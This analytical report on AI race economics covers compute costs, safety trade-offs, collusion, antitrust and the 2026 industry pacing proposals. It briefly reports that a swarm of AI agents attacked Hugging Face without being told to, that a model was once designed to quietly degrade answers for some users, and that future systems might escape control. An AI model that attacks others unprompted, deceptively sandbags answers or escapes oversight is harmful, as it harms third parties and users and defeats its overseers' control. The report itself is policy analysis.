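A developer that buys 1 percent less compute for safety lowers its safety by α percent. If it also buys 1 percent less compute for performance, its performance falls by β percent, which raises its safety by θβ percent. Higher prices make developers cut both, so identical developers become safer if θβ is greater than α (θ > α/β) and less safe if it is smaller.

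Two invented cases each involve two identical developers. In both cases, α and β are 0.5, each developer starts with a 95 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, and a disaster causes each a loss equal to the value of the prize. The price of compute then doubles.

| | Safety little affected by performance (θ = 0.5) | Safety strongly affected (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disaster before | 9.8% | 9.8% |
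| If both developers halve both kinds of compute | 11.4% | 7.0% |
| After each chooses its best mix at the new price | 10.9% | 8.7% |

Halving safety compute multiplies safety by 0.71 in both cases. Halving performance compute multiplies safety by 1.19 in the first case and by 2 in the second. Together, these changes lower safety by 16 percent in the first case and raise it by 41 percent in the second. Developers then shift compute towards safety if disasters have become more likely, because each unit of safety compute prevents more of them, and towards performance if disasters have become less likely. After these adjustments, doubling the price changes the chance of a disaster by only about one percentage point either way.

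Which case AI resembles probably depends on the danger. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, which found that helpfulness and harmlessness improved similarly as language models got larger. That suggests a low θ, but harmlessness in a chatbot mostly means refusing bad requests, so the finding is weak evidence about how hard it would be to control a system more capable than its developers.

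*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should push companies to invest in preventing many kinds of accident, since safety is hard to separate from product quality, but that frontier developers neglect research on catastrophes that have not happened yet. If θ is low for ordinary accidents and high for catastrophes, more expensive compute could make products slightly less reliable while making a catastrophe less likely.

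Jensen and colleagues solved their model numerically for many sets of values but did not prove their results in general. Developers in the model also cannot enter or leave the market, so the results cover only the case where everyone stays and buys less.

### When compute gets cheaper for one developer

When prices rise, a developer with a long contract keeps paying the old price while its rivals pay the new one, which has much the same effect as a subsidy. Jensen and colleagues study such subsidies by giving one of two developers cheaper compute.

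An enormous subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured developer can use its cheap compute for safety. This assumes the prize is fixed. If the favoured developer also wants a more capable AI for its own sake, it has a reason to keep improving performance after its rival has given up. A smaller subsidy can raise the danger, because the favoured developer increases performance while its rival is still close enough to compete.

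If one developer is better at turning compute into performance, which one to help depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues modelled halving the price of compute for one of two developers when one was twice as productive as the other. With a moderately high θ, helping the stronger developer was safest. With a very high θ, helping neither was safest, though helping the stronger was still better than helping the weaker. Narrowing the gap between the two makes both cut corners on safety, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. With a low θ, both developers invest in safety anyway, and helping the weaker one can be better.

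Helping the more careful developer can backfire. Suppose one developer thinks safety is harder to achieve than its rival does. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the more worried developer is better if the two disagree strongly and only the winner can cause a disaster. If they disagree only a little, it may be better to subsidise the less worried one.

They also tried a second meaning of careful, in which the careful developer expects to lose twice as much from a disaster as its rival does. In one of their examples, subsidising the less careful developer was safer at every value of θ, because that developer responds more strongly to competition. If its rival gets cheap compute, it cuts safety to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for that, since a disaster at either company hurts both. If the less careful developer gets the cheap compute, it is under less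 pressure to cut safety, and its rival will not cut safety much to catch up. In another example, where safety compute was ten times as productive and performance compute half as productive, helping the careful developer was safer when θ was high.

Rules that favour developers with good safety records, for instance by giving them permits first, could make rivals less safe if they give a slightly safer company only a modest head start. OpenAI and Anthropic are close to level, so neither seems likely to get the overwhelming advantage that makes a subsidy reliably safe.

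### Splitting resources among more developers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) considers the number of developers and their resources together. In its model, firms compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe but delays arrival. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises total speed and makes a catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives.

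A small example, invented for this report, has the same features. A pool of compute and staff would produce AGI in two years on average if developers put all of it into speed. The developers share the pool equally, and each one's chance of finishing first is proportional to the resources it puts into speed. The winner's AGI would have a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if the winner put all its resources into speed, and a 25 percent chance if it put in half. A catastrophe is as bad for every developer as winning is good, and a payoff loses about 5 percent of its value for each year of waiting. The table shows how developers split their resources when none would gain by changing its own split.

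| Developers | Share spent on speed | Chance of catastrophe | Average wait for AGI | Chance with half the pool | Wait with half the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 21.4% | 4.7 years | 22.1% | 9.0 years |
| 3 | 50% | 25.0% | 4.0 years | 25.0% | 8.0 years |
| 5 | 56% | 27.8% | 3.6 years | 27.3% | 7.3 years |

More rivals push each developer toward speed because they reduce the expected harm from hurrying more than they reduce the benefit. If one developer spends 10 percent more on speed, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52.4 percent against one equal rival and from 20 to 21.6 percent against four, a gain about a third smaller. But the developer suffers from its own lower safety only if it wins, which happens 60 percent less often with four rivals than with one.

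### The critical market size

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect to lose from someone achieving AGI. Below that size, firms can expect to gain.

In the invented example, if D is the chance of catastrophe and N the number of developers, each developer's expected payoff when AGI arrives is

(1 − D) × prize ÷ N − D × loss from a catastrophe

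With the prize and the loss both set at 1, this is 0.39 − 0.21 = 0.18 for two developers. For three it is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so three is the critical size. For five it is 0.14 − 0.28 = −0.14, and each of the five would be better off if nobody built AGI.

But none of the five developers gains by stopping alone. A developer that quits gives up its 14 percent chance of the prize and still faces roughly a 28 percent chance of catastrophe from the other four. Dziuda gives this explanation in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, and it may help explain why some AI company leaders warn about the technology while investing billions in it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result about when to deploy. A shared catastrophe lowers every competitor's payoff equally, so its size cancels out of the decision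 and deters no one.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes a catastrophe less likely below the critical size and more likely above it. In the invented example, the effect on risk reverses because speed also shortens the wait for AGI. With two developers, AGI is worth having on average, so each wants to shorten the wait. If both have plenty of resources, the wait is already short, so each gains less by hurrying and can move resources to safety. With five, AGI is a loss on average, so each developer gains a little by going slowly and delaying it. If its rivals have plenty of resources, AGI will arrive soon whatever it does, so its caution causes less delay and it puts more resources into speed.

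### What this implies for a rise in costs

We can infer from these results that higher costs make developers slightly more careful when there are many of them and slightly less careful when there are few. The sizes of these effects come only from the invented example. There, if costs halve what every developer can buy and nobody leaves, AGI takes about twice as long, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 21.4 to 22.1 percent with two developers but falls from 27.8 to 27.3 percent with five.

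If the cost drives out three of the five and the other two take over the whole pool, the chance of catastrophe falls from 27.8 to 21.4 percent, and the average wait rises only from 3.6 to 4.7 years. If the pool also shrinks by half, the risk is 22.1 percent and the wait is 9 years. In this example, the number of developers affects the risk more, and the size of the pool affects the timing more.

The example gives the extra years no value for safety. In Gan's model they are very valuable, because safety researchers keep learning while capability research slows. If that is right, a cost that shrinks the total supply of chips could reduce the danger much more than the table suggests, even if no developer leaves. A cost that only moves chips from failed companies to surviving ones would not add those years.

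### Fewer competitors with more support

Dziuda suggests in the UChicago Harris article that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can work on both safety and new capabilities. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, resource regulation and a cautious public developer can each improve welfare, but only in some environments. A public developer would add a competitor, but it could provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful.

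One objection to the support is that it speeds up development. If the two remaining developers in the invented example get twice the original pool, the chance of catastrophe falls from 21.4 to 20.8 percent, but the average wait for AGI falls from 4.7 to 2.4 years. Most people would probably not give up half the time to prepare for such a small cut in risk.

Governments could instead support safety research directly, but developers may race faster in response, as they do in Gan's model when they have to spend more on safety. If three developers in the model learned 25 percent more from each month of safety research and kept their speed the same, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they race faster, raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. For the larger improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26 to 34 percent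 of the safety gain.

Another objection comes from Polborn (2025), one of the same economists. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* finds that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more makes everyone more careful. In its model, players choose how much to restrain a risky technology. Less restraint makes the technology stronger, but past some unknown point it causes a catastrophe that destroys everyone. The danger depends on the least restrained player. Anyone more careful than that player would be weaker and no safer, so all players choose the same level of restraint.

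If the risk rises steadily as restraint falls, Polborn's formula for the chance of catastrophe is

1 ÷ [1 + N²(1 + π/N) ÷ ((N − 1)απ)]

Here π is the value the most eager player places on winning, on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 1. A 1 percent advantage in technology raises a player's odds of beating a rival by about α percent. The table uses π = 0.1, so even the most eager player fears a catastrophe ten times as much as it values winning.

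| Players | Strength matters less (α = 3) | Strength matters a lot (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

With more players, a small increase in strength is less likely to win the prize. The danger to the player taking the risk hardly changes, because a catastrophe kills it however many others die too. In the invented example, though, a developer's lower safety matters only if it wins, so hurrying adds less risk as rivals join. Polborn's assumption fits better if several developers release systems of similar ability and any of them could cause the catastrophe. The race model fits better if the first system to pass some threshold is the dangerous one.

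Polborn's result has conditions too. The table assumes that the players settle on the safest possible outcome, but it is always possible that everyone drops all restraint instead, because one careful player cannot make a reckless field safe. Polborn proves that extra players help only when π is at most 1. If the most eager player valued winning at ten times the loss from a catastrophe, the danger would rise as the field grew from two players to four.

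Polborn also finds that the level of danger depends only on the most eager player. Rising costs mostly remove the developers with the least money, who are not necessarily the most eager. If a cautious developer leaves and the most eager one stays, the field becomes slightly more dangerous in his model.

### Do developers under pressure cut safety first?

In the best-known case, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to give 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that much and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that his team had been struggling for compute.

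The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to assess new models, down from months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites reports of rushed tests for dangerous abilities as part of its evidence that catastrophic risks are neglected.

OpenAI was growing fast in both years, so these cases fit pressure from rivals better than a shrinking budget. They support the race models' claim that competition pulls resources away from safety. They are much weaker evidence about a company that has just lost a fifth of its compute, and because they predate the 2026 shortage, they can't show whether it hurt safety teams more than other researchers. Demis Hassabis's frustration at how little of Google's compute went to long-term research is more relevant, but long-term research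 includes much more than safety.

Developers must run the safety tests that the law requires, and filters that stop customers from misusing a model help sell it. Research on controlling future systems is easier to cut, because a company short of chips can postpone it without breaking a rule or losing a sale. A company close to bankruptcy has even less reason to fund this research, since a court could take little from the company after an accident. The survivors most likely to cut the research may therefore be those that barely stayed in business.

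## Is it easier for a few developers to agree to slow down?

Fewer developers could also slow down by agreement. The agreement can be unspoken, with each developer holding back because it expects the others to speed up as soon as it does. Economists have studied such agreements mainly in pricing, where they harm customers, and have a simple condition for how many companies can sustain one.

### Why numbers matter for unwritten agreements

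Suppose n identical companies sell the same product and would together earn M a period at a high price. If all of them keep to that price, each earns M/n. A company that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole market and earns almost M, but only until its rivals notice. They then cut their prices to cost, and nobody earns a profit again. Let δ be the weight a company gives to the next period's profit relative to this one's. Keeping to the high price is worth M/n + δM/n + δ²M/n and so on, which adds up to M/(n(1 − δ)). Cheating doesn't pay if this is at least M, which means

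δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

A company that breaks an agreement gains more in a crowded market, because it takes customers from more rivals, while its share of the cooperative profit is smaller. For the agreement to hold, two companies must each give future profit a weight of at least 0.5, and five must each give it at least 0.8.

A company that looks one month ahead values next month's profit at about 0.98 or 0.99 of this month's, which would be enough to sustain cooperation among dozens of companies. Cooperation breaks down in practice because the relevant period is the time rivals take to notice and respond, rather than a fixed month. The table assumes that future profit loses value at a rate of 30 percent a year.

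| Companies | Weight needed on the next period | Longest time rivals can take to respond |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 28 months |
| 3 | 0.67 | 16 months |
| 5 | 0.80 | 9 months |
| 10 | 0.90 | 4 months |

If companies differ in size, the smallest is the most tempted to cheat. A company with a share s of the profit will keep to the agreement only if it puts a weight of at least 1 − s on future profit. In a market with shares of 40, 40, 10, 5 and 5 percent, the two smallest companies need a weight of at least 0.95. If rising costs drive them out and the others divide their customers in proportion to their own shares, the smallest remaining company has 11 percent and needs only 0.89.

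This condition shows when cooperation can last, but not whether it will start. Selling at cost in every period is also an equilibrium, no matter how few or how patient the companies are.

Laboratory experiments give some idea of which outcome to expect. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler had participants act as companies in Cournot markets of two to five companies. They chose how much to sell, faced the same rivals in every round and could not talk to them. Some pairs limited their sales, which kept the price up. Groups of three sold about as much as the Cournot model predicts for companies that don't cooperate. Groups of four or five never colluded, and some sold clearly more than that.

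Competitors find it much easier to cooperate when they can talk. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) compared experimental price-setting markets with and without chat. Chat raised profits for every number of companies tested, with the largest gain in medium-sized markets, and participants kept colluding after the experimenters turned it off. If the same holds for AI, the number of developers matters most when they can't talk about what they want to limit.

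Rising costs seem unlikely to reduce the number of frontier developers to two, because the five with the most compute can best afford higher costs.

### How restraint on research differs from restraint on price

An agreement to slow down could be harder to monitor than an agreement on prices, which anyone can look up. Training runs are private, and rivals may learn how good a model is only when its developer releases it. Even an honest developer could find it hard to prove that it had slowed down.

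Cheating on an agreement to slow research can also bring a lasting reward, whereas a company that breaks a price agreement loses its advantage when rivals match its lower price. A developer that secretly races for six months may stay six months ahead after its rivals start racing too, and its lead may grow if its better model helps build the next one.

Restraint is easier in research than in pricing in one respect, because a developer that races towards a catastrophe could be among its victims, while a price cutter doesn't put itself in danger. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this danger in a model of two firms that care only about profit.

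### Two firms that can each slow down

Each of the two firms in the model chooses at every moment how fast to advance, at a speed between 0 and 1. Society's ability to keep AI safe improves at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. When the more capable firm advances beyond what society can keep safe, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm can race at speed 1 or pace itself at speed g.

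A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. Suppose, as an invented example, that α is 60 percent a year, β is 40 percent and g is 0.5, and that the yearly danger is the same however far the firms are past the threshold. A firm that slows down alone gives up half of α, or 30 points of profit growth a year. If its rival slows down too, the firm gets back 20 of those points because the rival's progress takes away less of its profit. A joint slowdown therefore costs each firm only 10 points a year.

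| Yearly danger of disaster while past the threshold | What the two firms do |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | Both race, since even a joint slowdown costs more than the risk it removes |
| 10% to 30% | Either both race or both pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Over 30% | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, since a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't |

In general, the cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Faster safety research lowers both. If safety advanced at 0.8 instead of 0.5 in the example, the cutoffs would be 4 and 12 percent. When the danger grows with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace the constant rate with an average called the effective hazard.

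When the danger is in the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but they may still race because slowing down benefits a firm only if the other follows. A firm that slows down alone may lose little. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with the danger near the top of this range, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, finds that the rival is still racing, and starts racing again. The leader ends up only about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had never slowed down.

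The cutoffs in the invented example are high enough that two firms that cared only about profit would race if they accepted the 5 to 10 percent total chance of disaster from surveys of AI researchers. But a disaster in this model is anything that ends both firms' profits, which could include an accident that led governments to shut down the industry. Fudenberg and Koh also note that firms would pace more readily if they cared about the harm to everyone else.

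In the next version of the model, each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its system after a fixed delay. A firm can now race for the whole delay before its rival notices, and it keeps the lead it gains. With the same invented numbers and future profit discounted at 30 percent a year, the formula gives the longest delay at which both firms would still pace.

| Yearly danger | Longest delay before a rival's progress shows |
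|---|---|
| 11% | 3 months |
| 12% | 6 months |
| 15% | 15 months |
| 20% | 35 months |
| 30% or more | Any delay |

When progress is hidden, both firms may race at any level of danger, even above 30 percent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms let outside evaluators track their unreleased models, which would shorten the delay. Their model shows that getting down to two firms would not rule out a race, but it doesn't show how much harder slowing down would be for five.

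### What the companies agreed in 2026

The companies came closest to agreeing on a slower pace in the autumn of 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement urging the US government to support international work on the tools for pacing AI development. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thought this had made progress much faster since the summer. He was also worried because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to.

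Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators such as METR, an organization that tests frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination on speed would need government support.

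The replies were friendly but mostly avoided the question of speed. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the full plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, withholding capabilities would make restraint harder to sustain, because rivals would take longer to discover a firm's progress.

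Days later, OpenAI revealed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September. The Associated Press described the accord as voluntary and reported that it covers a board committee, controls and audits.

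At the end of November Anthropic went further on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a federal law and described what the company had already done. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. It will wait longer if this work is not good enough by January. After finishing a model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model in research on making the next one more capable.

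| Step in 2026 | Who took it | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with wide access | Anthropic, then OpenAI | None |
| Safety talks | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | None announced |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | None |
| Later start for the next model | Anthropic alone | At least six weeks |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Anthropic alone, on trial | 14 days |

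By the end of November, no two developers had announced a common limit on speed. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile report on Amodei's second essay. OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly level, their chief executives both said the danger called for a slower pace, and they had been talking for weeks. Two firms in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model might behave this way, and so might two firms that think the danger to their own profits is small, whatever their leaders say in public.

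The six-week delay is a real sacrifice if, as Amodei wrote, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic may have given up less than it appears. It was short of compute in the autumn, and delaying a large training run frees chips for other work. Its small-scale research also continued. In Gan's model, one developer that almost stops its research achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, and a six-week delay is a much smaller step than almost stopping.

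The 14-day wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. If a developer finished a frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of capability research for 12 percent of the time, and the proposed legal wait would do so for 50 to 75 percent, although it could still use older models. Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the essay.

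Checking such promises has already proved difficult. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers are giving evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator with less access than an employee can't rule out a hidden model. Even an evaluator with full access doesn't help rivals trust each other unless it is allowed to share its findings with them, which competition law complicates.

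### The antitrust obstacle

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Competitors break it if they agree to produce less, because this raises prices just as price-fixing would. Some legal experts cited by Yildirim think a coordinated pause in AI development could count as such an "output restriction". A company that breaks the law can face criminal charges, and its customers can sue for three times their losses.

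Developers might not be able to defend an agreement to slow down by arguing that it was for safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price because it thought low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful, and the case for an agreed slowdown depends on much the same argument about competition.

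The act covers agreements, not similar decisions that companies reach separately. Anthropic may therefore delay a model and hope that others do the same. American courts have also protected joint lobbying since 1961, so developers can ask Congress together to limit the pace of development, but they can't safely agree on a limit among themselves. They can still cooperate without talking, which Huck, Normann and Oechssler found only in the smallest markets, but they lose the communication that helped firms cooperate in larger ones.

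Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of a lawsuit can deter companies from even lawful cooperation. The paper considers cooperation such as testing one another's models, sharing accident reports, pooling compute for safety work, and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. It examines four legal concerns: output restrictions, price fixing, dividing up markets, and exchanging sensitive information. An evaluator that told one developer how capable its rival's unreleased model was could raise the last of these. It might avoid the problem by reporting only whether each company had kept to the agreed limit.

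Felstead proposes new regulatory guidance, and new laws modelled on those that already allow some joint research and information sharing. Under one of these, in place since 1984, companies that register a joint research venture owe only actual damages, not triple damages, if a court finds against the venture. In July 2026, senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would exempt some cooperation between AI developers on security and safety. Amodei asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation, either through a standards body or with waivers.

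Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said he didn't expect to need a waiver. He pointed out that airlines already share safety information, and that the Obama administration had cleared companies to share information about cyberattacks. These precedents probably cover most of what the three companies have said they are discussing. They don't cover an agreement to slow AI development, because airlines share safety information without agreeing to limit their flights.

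The officials who would have to approve an exemption were wary. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, doubted Congress could pass an AI bill soon.

A law that set the limit would avoid most of this trouble, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making an agreement. Amodei's second essay proposes such a law. It would let the authorities block training or release when a model falls short of safety standards, and let a qualified agency extend the wait before a new model helps build its successor.

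### Would a slowdown protect the companies already ahead?

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, called the leaders' request for looser competition rules "a cartel by another name" and objected to dominant companies writing the standards for everyone else. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning when it proposed slowing down. He doesn't think the industry should police itself.

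The simple version of Sutton's model shows why leading developers might welcome a limit on spending. When customers spend a total of 900, each of three developers earns 100 and spends all of it on quality. If a common rule halves what developers spend on quality, customers still spend 900 and each developer keeps 50 as profit, which is what a cartel would want.

But the same rule also makes it cheaper to compete. A fourth developer would earn 56 and need to spend only 50, so it could now enter at a profit. Total spending on quality would then be 200 instead of 300, so there would be more companies but less research. The leaders would keep their extra profit only if something else, such as an expensive licence or a closed standards body, kept the fourth developer out.

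This gives a partial reply to Gomez. A speed limit at the frontier slows whoever is ahead and gives followers time to catch up, whereas a flat compliance cost on everyone favors the leader. Amodei's principles apply only to companies at or near the frontier. He also opposes using federal law to block stricter state rules, and he thinks that obeying the new law shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would not be expected to request either. But his proposals also include mandatory audits, tests and evaluators, which a follower would have to pay for just as it became a serious rival.

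Another objection is that concentration is dangerous whoever causes it. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, compares frontier AI with the telegraph. Western Union bought up its rivals, and in the 1880s Americans paid 38 cents to send ten words while the English paid 25 cents for twenty. He argues that customers who can choose between many models will reward the safer ones. He concedes that more frontier developers could make the worst accidents more likely, but thinks stagnation under a few companies is certain while catastrophe is only possible.

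Someone who thinks a catastrophe is fairly likely would see slower progress as the purpose of the rule. Frazier's mechanism also works best for failures that customers can see. A company choosing a model can find out how often the model gives wrong answers, but not how likely its successor is to escape control.

Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, worries in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* about who gets to decide. He describes a policy under which Anthropic's product could quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski wants a public research commons with enough compute to work near the frontier, so that outsiders can find the leaders' mistakes, though he admits it couldn't match the largest companies' budgets. The commons would give evaluators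 and governments independent experts, but it would not slow anyone down, and it might help followers catch up if it published better methods.

Others think the proposed slowdown is too weak to be worth debating. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

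### Developers outside the agreement

A slowdown agreed to by the leading American developers, or imposed on them by Congress, would not bind Chinese developers or anyone running a model whose parameters are already public. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei, in his second essay, puts American developers' lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. That lead limits how much extra time an American slowdown could provide.

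If the leading developers slow down while the others continue as before, they can delay the frontier by no more than their lead. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and halve their speed, while Chinese developers don't slow down. The Chinese developers catch up after 12 months, when the frontier has advanced by only six months' worth of progress, a delay of six months. From then on the Chinese developers set the pace, and the delay stops growing. If the Americans had cut their speed by three-quarters, the Chinese would have caught up after eight months, and the delay would still have been six months.

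That calculation assumes that followers would advance just as fast if the leaders slowed down. If part of their progress comes from copying the leaders, they would slow down too, and the delay would be longer.

| Share of followers' progress that comes from the leaders | Delay with a 6-month lead | Delay with a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half | 12 months | 24 months |
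| Three-quarters | 24 months | 48 months |

Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. On these figures, an agreement among American companies would gain that much time if Chinese developers owed about half of their progress to the leaders. MiniMax and Z.ai spend heavily on experiments, which suggests the share may be smaller. But Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips than the Americans and might struggle to keep up the present pace alone. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, and doubts that China would push the frontier very far after catching up.

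A single company can do little to delay the frontier. Anthropic, for example, has almost no lead over OpenAI, so the frontier would advance almost as fast if Anthropic slowed down alone. If both companies slowed down, the delay would last about as long as Google needed to pass them, perhaps a few months.

Outsiders would also gain customers if the leaders held back their best models. Some buyers would turn to open-weight models, and their money would pay for the outsiders' next training runs.

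Higher costs in the United States have a similar gap, because a Texas permit freeze, an American copyright ruling or California's safety law does not raise the cost of training a model in Hangzhou. A Chinese company that offers its models in Europe does have to follow the EU's AI Act. An agreement can include a clause that releases American developers if a foreign rival catches up. A lack of power lines or a court judgment would be harder for them to escape, so a slowdown caused by costs could continue even once it was delaying only them.

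Amodei's answer is to raise the outsiders' costs too. He wants the US government to keep its export controls on chips while it negotiates with China, and Mowshowitz lists three chip-control bills that he supports. Tighter controls would lengthen the lead, so a domestic agreement could give developers more time. They also make negotiation harder. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry and preserve an American monopoly. Trump rejected the slowdown as well, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

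Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, having only two sides would not guarantee restraint there either. Each government would probably also take longer to find a secret training program in the other country than OpenAI would take to hear about one at Anthropic. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It could help each side hear sooner of an accident in the other's laboratories, but neither has promised to use it to disclose how capable its unreleased models are.
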